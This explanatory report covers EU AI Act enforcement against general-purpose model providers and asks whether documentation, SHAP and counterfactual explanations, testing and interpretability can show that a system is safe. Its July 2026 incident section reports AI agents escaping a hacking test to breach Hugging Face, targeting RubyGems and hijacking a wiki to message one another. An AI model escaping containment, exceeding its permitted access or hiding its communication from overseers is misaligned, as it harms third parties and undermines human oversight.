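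Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Before doing so, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider, who can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling is therefore €15 million for a company with a turnover of €200 million and €600 million for one with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission can impose these fines on providers that break the rules, refuse access to a model, or give incomplete or misleading answers to a request. A provider that embellishes its documentation risks a fine if someone checks it.

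The AI Office may have too few staff to check much. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### The July 2026 incident

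Two weeks before the powers took effect, OpenAI models broke out of a test of their hacking abilities and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face reported the intrusion first, without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

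Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. But a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed a similar incident, had both informed the Commission "bilaterally" before going public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office. If the official was right, Benifei's complaint is wrong about the Commission, but it still partly holds for Parliament and the public because the Act doesn't require anyone to publish incident reports.

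It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the incident. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) notes that nobody knows how this applies when a model escapes a test its developer meant to contain. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, nevertheless conclude that the incident was reportable, but warn that future ones may not be.

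The records of two other incidents are less complete. Independent security researchers say OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, a software registry, in May. OpenAI says it could not confirm that the agents tried to exploit security flaws there, and a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report. Earlier in the year, OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another. Euractiv writes that OpenAI didn't report this either, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* seems more reliable on this point because it cites a named Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier. He confirmed that a report had arrived but would not give its date. The Code sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, and an incident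 with no demonstrated harm fits neither category well.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Some accounts give 29 August, which can't be right because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had confirmed the first requests to Euractiv by 26 August.

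One set of requests, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-content summary or had not answered its informal questions. The other set went to some developers of the most advanced models, but she didn't name the companies. The Commission asked them how they protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen said some providers received no request because they were already in close dialogue with the AI Office. By mid-September, the Commission had not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

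By October the Commission had confirmed that it wanted information from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. In November it sent them further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, a question more closely related to opacity than anything in the Model Documentation Form.

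The Commission had announced no fine or finding of a breach by early December. It was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

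## Can meeting these requirements show that a system is safe?

Most of what the AI Act asks of providers is information. An inspector who reads it might want to conclude any of the following, and each conclusion needs its own evidence:

- *The documents are complete.* The inspector has to compare them with what the company knows, which takes access to its staff and internal data.
- *The explanations match what the model does.* Someone has to run the model on changed inputs and see whether its outputs move as the explanations imply.
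- *The system will behave safely in conditions nobody has tested.* This takes a reason to believe that the behaviour seen in tests will continue elsewhere. A complete file doesn't supply one, and neither does an accurate explanation of past outputs.

### What outside access adds, and what redaction takes away

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public version described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR suggested that "roughly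 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was compatible with that figure, since 1.97 is less than two. An inspector with only the public report could have found no error in the sentence and still underestimated the figure. The difference mattered for the assessment of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

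Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. So even with unusual access to the company and its data, METR could not produce a precise estimate.

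A careful outsider can find some omissions from a report's text alone. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that the argument in Anthropic's February report overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research well before it could fully automate it.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say which findings relied on the redacted information.

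Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly where. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who might have weighed it differently from METR can't do so without seeing it. The public still has to trust someone's judgement, though trusting METR's is better than trusting Anthropic's because METR isn't assessing itself. The AI Office is better placed than the public because it has a duty of confidentiality, so the worry about helping competitors is a much weaker reason to withhold information from it.

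### How counterfactuals and SHAP values work

A complete file can still contain explanations that mislead. Much of the research on this concerns two post-hoc methods, counterfactual explanations and SHAP.

Software produces a counterfactual explanation by searching near an applicant's data for a point where the model gives the opposite decision. This method guarantees that the explanation is correct, but only for that point.

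SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and splits the gap between that average and one person's prediction into a contribution for each feature. For a model with $d$ features, the contribution of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $v(S)$ is the average prediction when the features in $S$ are fixed at this person's values and the others vary as they do in the data. The square bracket is the change in this average when feature $j$ is added to $S$, and the fraction gives every order of adding features equal weight.

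In an invented example, a model predicts the risk of default from two features, missed payments and income. Its average prediction is 5%. The prediction is 9% if we fix only missed payments at the applicant's value, 6% if we fix only her income, and 12% if we fix both. Missed payments add 4 points if they come first and 6 if they come second, so their SHAP value is the average, 5. Income adds 1 or 3, so its value is 2. The average prediction and the two SHAP values add up to the applicant's prediction (5 + 5 + 2 = 12). With forty features there are $2^{40}$ sets of features to evaluate, about a trillion, so software usually estimates the values.

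### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties they think the Act calls for, and combined the ratings into a score for each group of articles. For Articles 13 and 14, which cover instructions and human oversight, SHAP had the highest score, 0.84.

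That number is the average of a score for faithfulness (NIST's explanation accuracy) and one for robustness. On faithfulness, SHAP got 5 for naming only features that influenced the output, 5 for missing none that did, and 3 for covering the model's full rationale. Dividing by five gives 1, 1 and 0.6. Missing nothing is mandatory on the authors' reading of the Act, so it has a weight of 1, while naming only real influences is preferable and has a weight of 0.75. They mark full coverage as required to a "reasonable" degree without stating its weight, but 0.75 reproduces their result:

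$$\frac{0.75\times 1+1\times 1+0.75\times 0.6}{0.75+1+0.75}=0.88.$$

On robustness, SHAP got 4 for stability and 4 for resistance to manipulation, which gives 0.80. The average of 0.88 and 0.80 is 0.84.

The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are expert judgements. ChatGPT drafted the first ratings from the researchers' guidelines, and the researchers then changed every one after going back to the literature. They found that different legal weights didn't change the ranking, but this test didn't vary the ratings. Sovrano and colleagues deny that the scores prove compliance and say that the ratings have meaning only relative to the other methods in the set. They also write that a score can be read as a percentage of regulatory alignment, which is hard to reconcile with this. SHAP's score of 0.84 is a reason to prefer it to LIME, which scores 0.30 by the same formula, but it doesn't mean that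 a provider using SHAP is 84% of the way to meeting Article 13.

### Why a correct explanation can still be uninformative

SHAP earned top marks for faithfulness, but even when it correctly calculates the contributions to one prediction, the recipient may not be able to infer much about the rest of the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that SHAP values are not informative in this sense about decision trees unless one can assume something further about the tree, such as a small depth.

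Their definition works by elimination. Suppose an applicant lists every model the bank might be using. She first crosses out the models that would have given her a different prediction, then those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative only if the second step leaves a less complex set of models than the first, as measured by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a set of functions can fit random noise. If the remaining models can still fit almost anything, she has learned almost nothing about how the bank would treat her next year, or someone similar today. An explanation of one prediction tells her about other cases only if she also knows something about how the model can vary between them, such as that it changes smoothly.

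The result changes if the model is assumed to be simple. Counterfactuals become informative if the model's output can't change faster than some known rate, and SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees. Real models may well be much simpler than the worst ones in the proof, but the applicant can't tell from the explanation whether the bank's model is, so the bank would have to tell her.

In their 2026 paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues show how this might go wrong for a borrower. A bank refuses a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her that $14,000 would have been enough. She saves $5,000 a year and reapplies at 34. She assumes that the advice still holds when she is two years older, and that having more than $14,000 wouldn't hurt. If the model is irregular enough, either assumption can be wrong, even though the original explanation was true.

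In their medical example, a doctor uses SHAP to explain a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, so his age lowers the prediction relative to the average. The doctor plots the SHAP values for age across many patients. Most people around 43 fall between −0.3 and −0.1, a 53-year-old is at about zero, and the values rise with age. It seems natural to conclude that the model would rate the 43-year-old as a higher risk if he were older.

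SHAP values that rise with age don't show that the model's prediction would rise if a patient were older. For another patient in the paper, the SHAP values of similar patients also rise with age, yet the prediction fell when the researchers changed only that patient's age. The plot shows only age's contribution to the prediction, and the contributions of other features can depend on age too. Exercise-induced angina, for example, might count for more at some ages than at others. To use made-up figures, if age's contribution rose by 0.10 while angina's dropped by 0.15, the prediction would fall by 0.05 even though the age plot still sloped upwards.

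Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach a card to each explanation, stating where the explanation holds. One card, for a loan applicant, states that saving 100 Deutschmarks would secure the loan and that saving more does no harm. It adds that the advice fails if she opens a checking account and that changing jobs might alter the decision. The card for the heart model shows a band around the changes in prediction that result from varying the age of each of the 50 most similar patients. The doctor can rely on the plot if the band is narrow, but a wide band means the plot shows little about how age affects the prediction.

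A card can warn the reader about a bad explanation but can't improve it. The region in which an explanation holds may be too small to be useful. Each method and each use needs its own card design, and the researchers have not yet tested whether cards prevent misreadings. The provider also has to calculate the card's contents, so an applicant without access to the model must take the stated limits on trust.

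### Do explanations help people catch errors?

The Act relies on human overseers to notice when a high-risk system is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a directly relevant experiment, whose design and analysis plan were registered in advance. The researchers showed 240 people sixteen used-car listings each and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave advice on every car, and half the participants also saw its written reasons. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right for 75% of them, as judged by three car experts.

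| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode the advice when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.007), while the drop in the second could easily be chance (p = 0.515). In a typical set of sixteen cars, four of which came with wrong advice, people caught about 1.6 of the errors without explanations and 1.5 with them. Their decisions still improved by about three percentage points overall, because they agreed more with a system that was usually right. If the system had been wrong often enough, the same tendency would have made their decisions worse. Even the best-performing group was right only 67% of the time and would have done better by accepting every piece of advice.

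Half the participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data. This extra disclosure made them less likely to catch errors. They overrode 35.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for the other participants.

The participants were ordinary car buyers with little at stake, and the explanations were text from a language model. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) instead tested eight versions of SHAP, a mathematical method, on 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. No version reliably made decisions more accurate than having no explanation, but three made participants substantially more confident. Standard technical measures of faithfulness also did not predict which explanations people found clear.

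In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on fact-checking, explanations that extracted the relevant evidence and showed how it supported the verdict did not make people rely more on wrong advice. This is somewhat encouraging, but it does not show that the explanations helped people catch more errors.

### Testing a system or reading it

If explanations do so little to reveal errors, perhaps regulators should focus less on them and more on results. The European Society for Organ Transplantation takes roughly this view in its position paper *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*. It wants trust to be based on demonstrated performance, including in patient groups that are often missing from the training data, and its most convincing evidence would be better outcomes in real use.

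Testing gives an inspector an error rate, which an explanation can't. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. This holds only if future cases come from the same mix as the tests, so it doesn't cover a hospital with different patients or a user trying to make the system fail. A system that recognised its knowledge limits could decline such cases, but testers would have to show that it does recognise those limits.

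In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues for models that people can read because a post-hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere. If it did, nobody would need the black box. Where the two differ, the explanation is wrong about what the model does. With a short decision tree, an inspector can work out the output for any input, including inputs nobody has tried.

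Reading a model's decision rule can reveal problems that its accuracy doesn't show. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a deliberately bad model to predict whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. Its accuracy is 93.7%, less than the 94.8% it would get by predicting that everyone will pass. Anyone who could read the rule would reject it, but the study's 83 participants could not see it. Those who saw the most supporting information, all of it accurate, agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others.

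Test results broken down by race and sex would also have exposed this model, but only if the tester had thought to check those groups. With an opaque system, nobody knows which tests are missing, which is the best argument against relying on testing without understanding the system. A readable model has a weaker version of the problem. The inspector knows what it will do in a new situation but must still judge whether that is safe. For example, a lending rule that worked in a boom may work poorly in a recession.

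Rudin's remedy isn't available for the most advanced general-purpose models, because no model simple enough to read performs nearly as well. Researchers are instead trying to understand how the opaque models work internally. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed the standard view that a single neuron, one of a network's basic computing units, mixes unrelated concepts. He estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are treated separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

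These results may make models easier to inspect than many researchers had assumed. They are still far from showing that a model is safe, because an inspector who knows what each neuron does can't predict from that alone what billions of connections between them will produce on an unfamiliar input. For now, overseers often depend on the reasoning models write before they answer, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for oversight.
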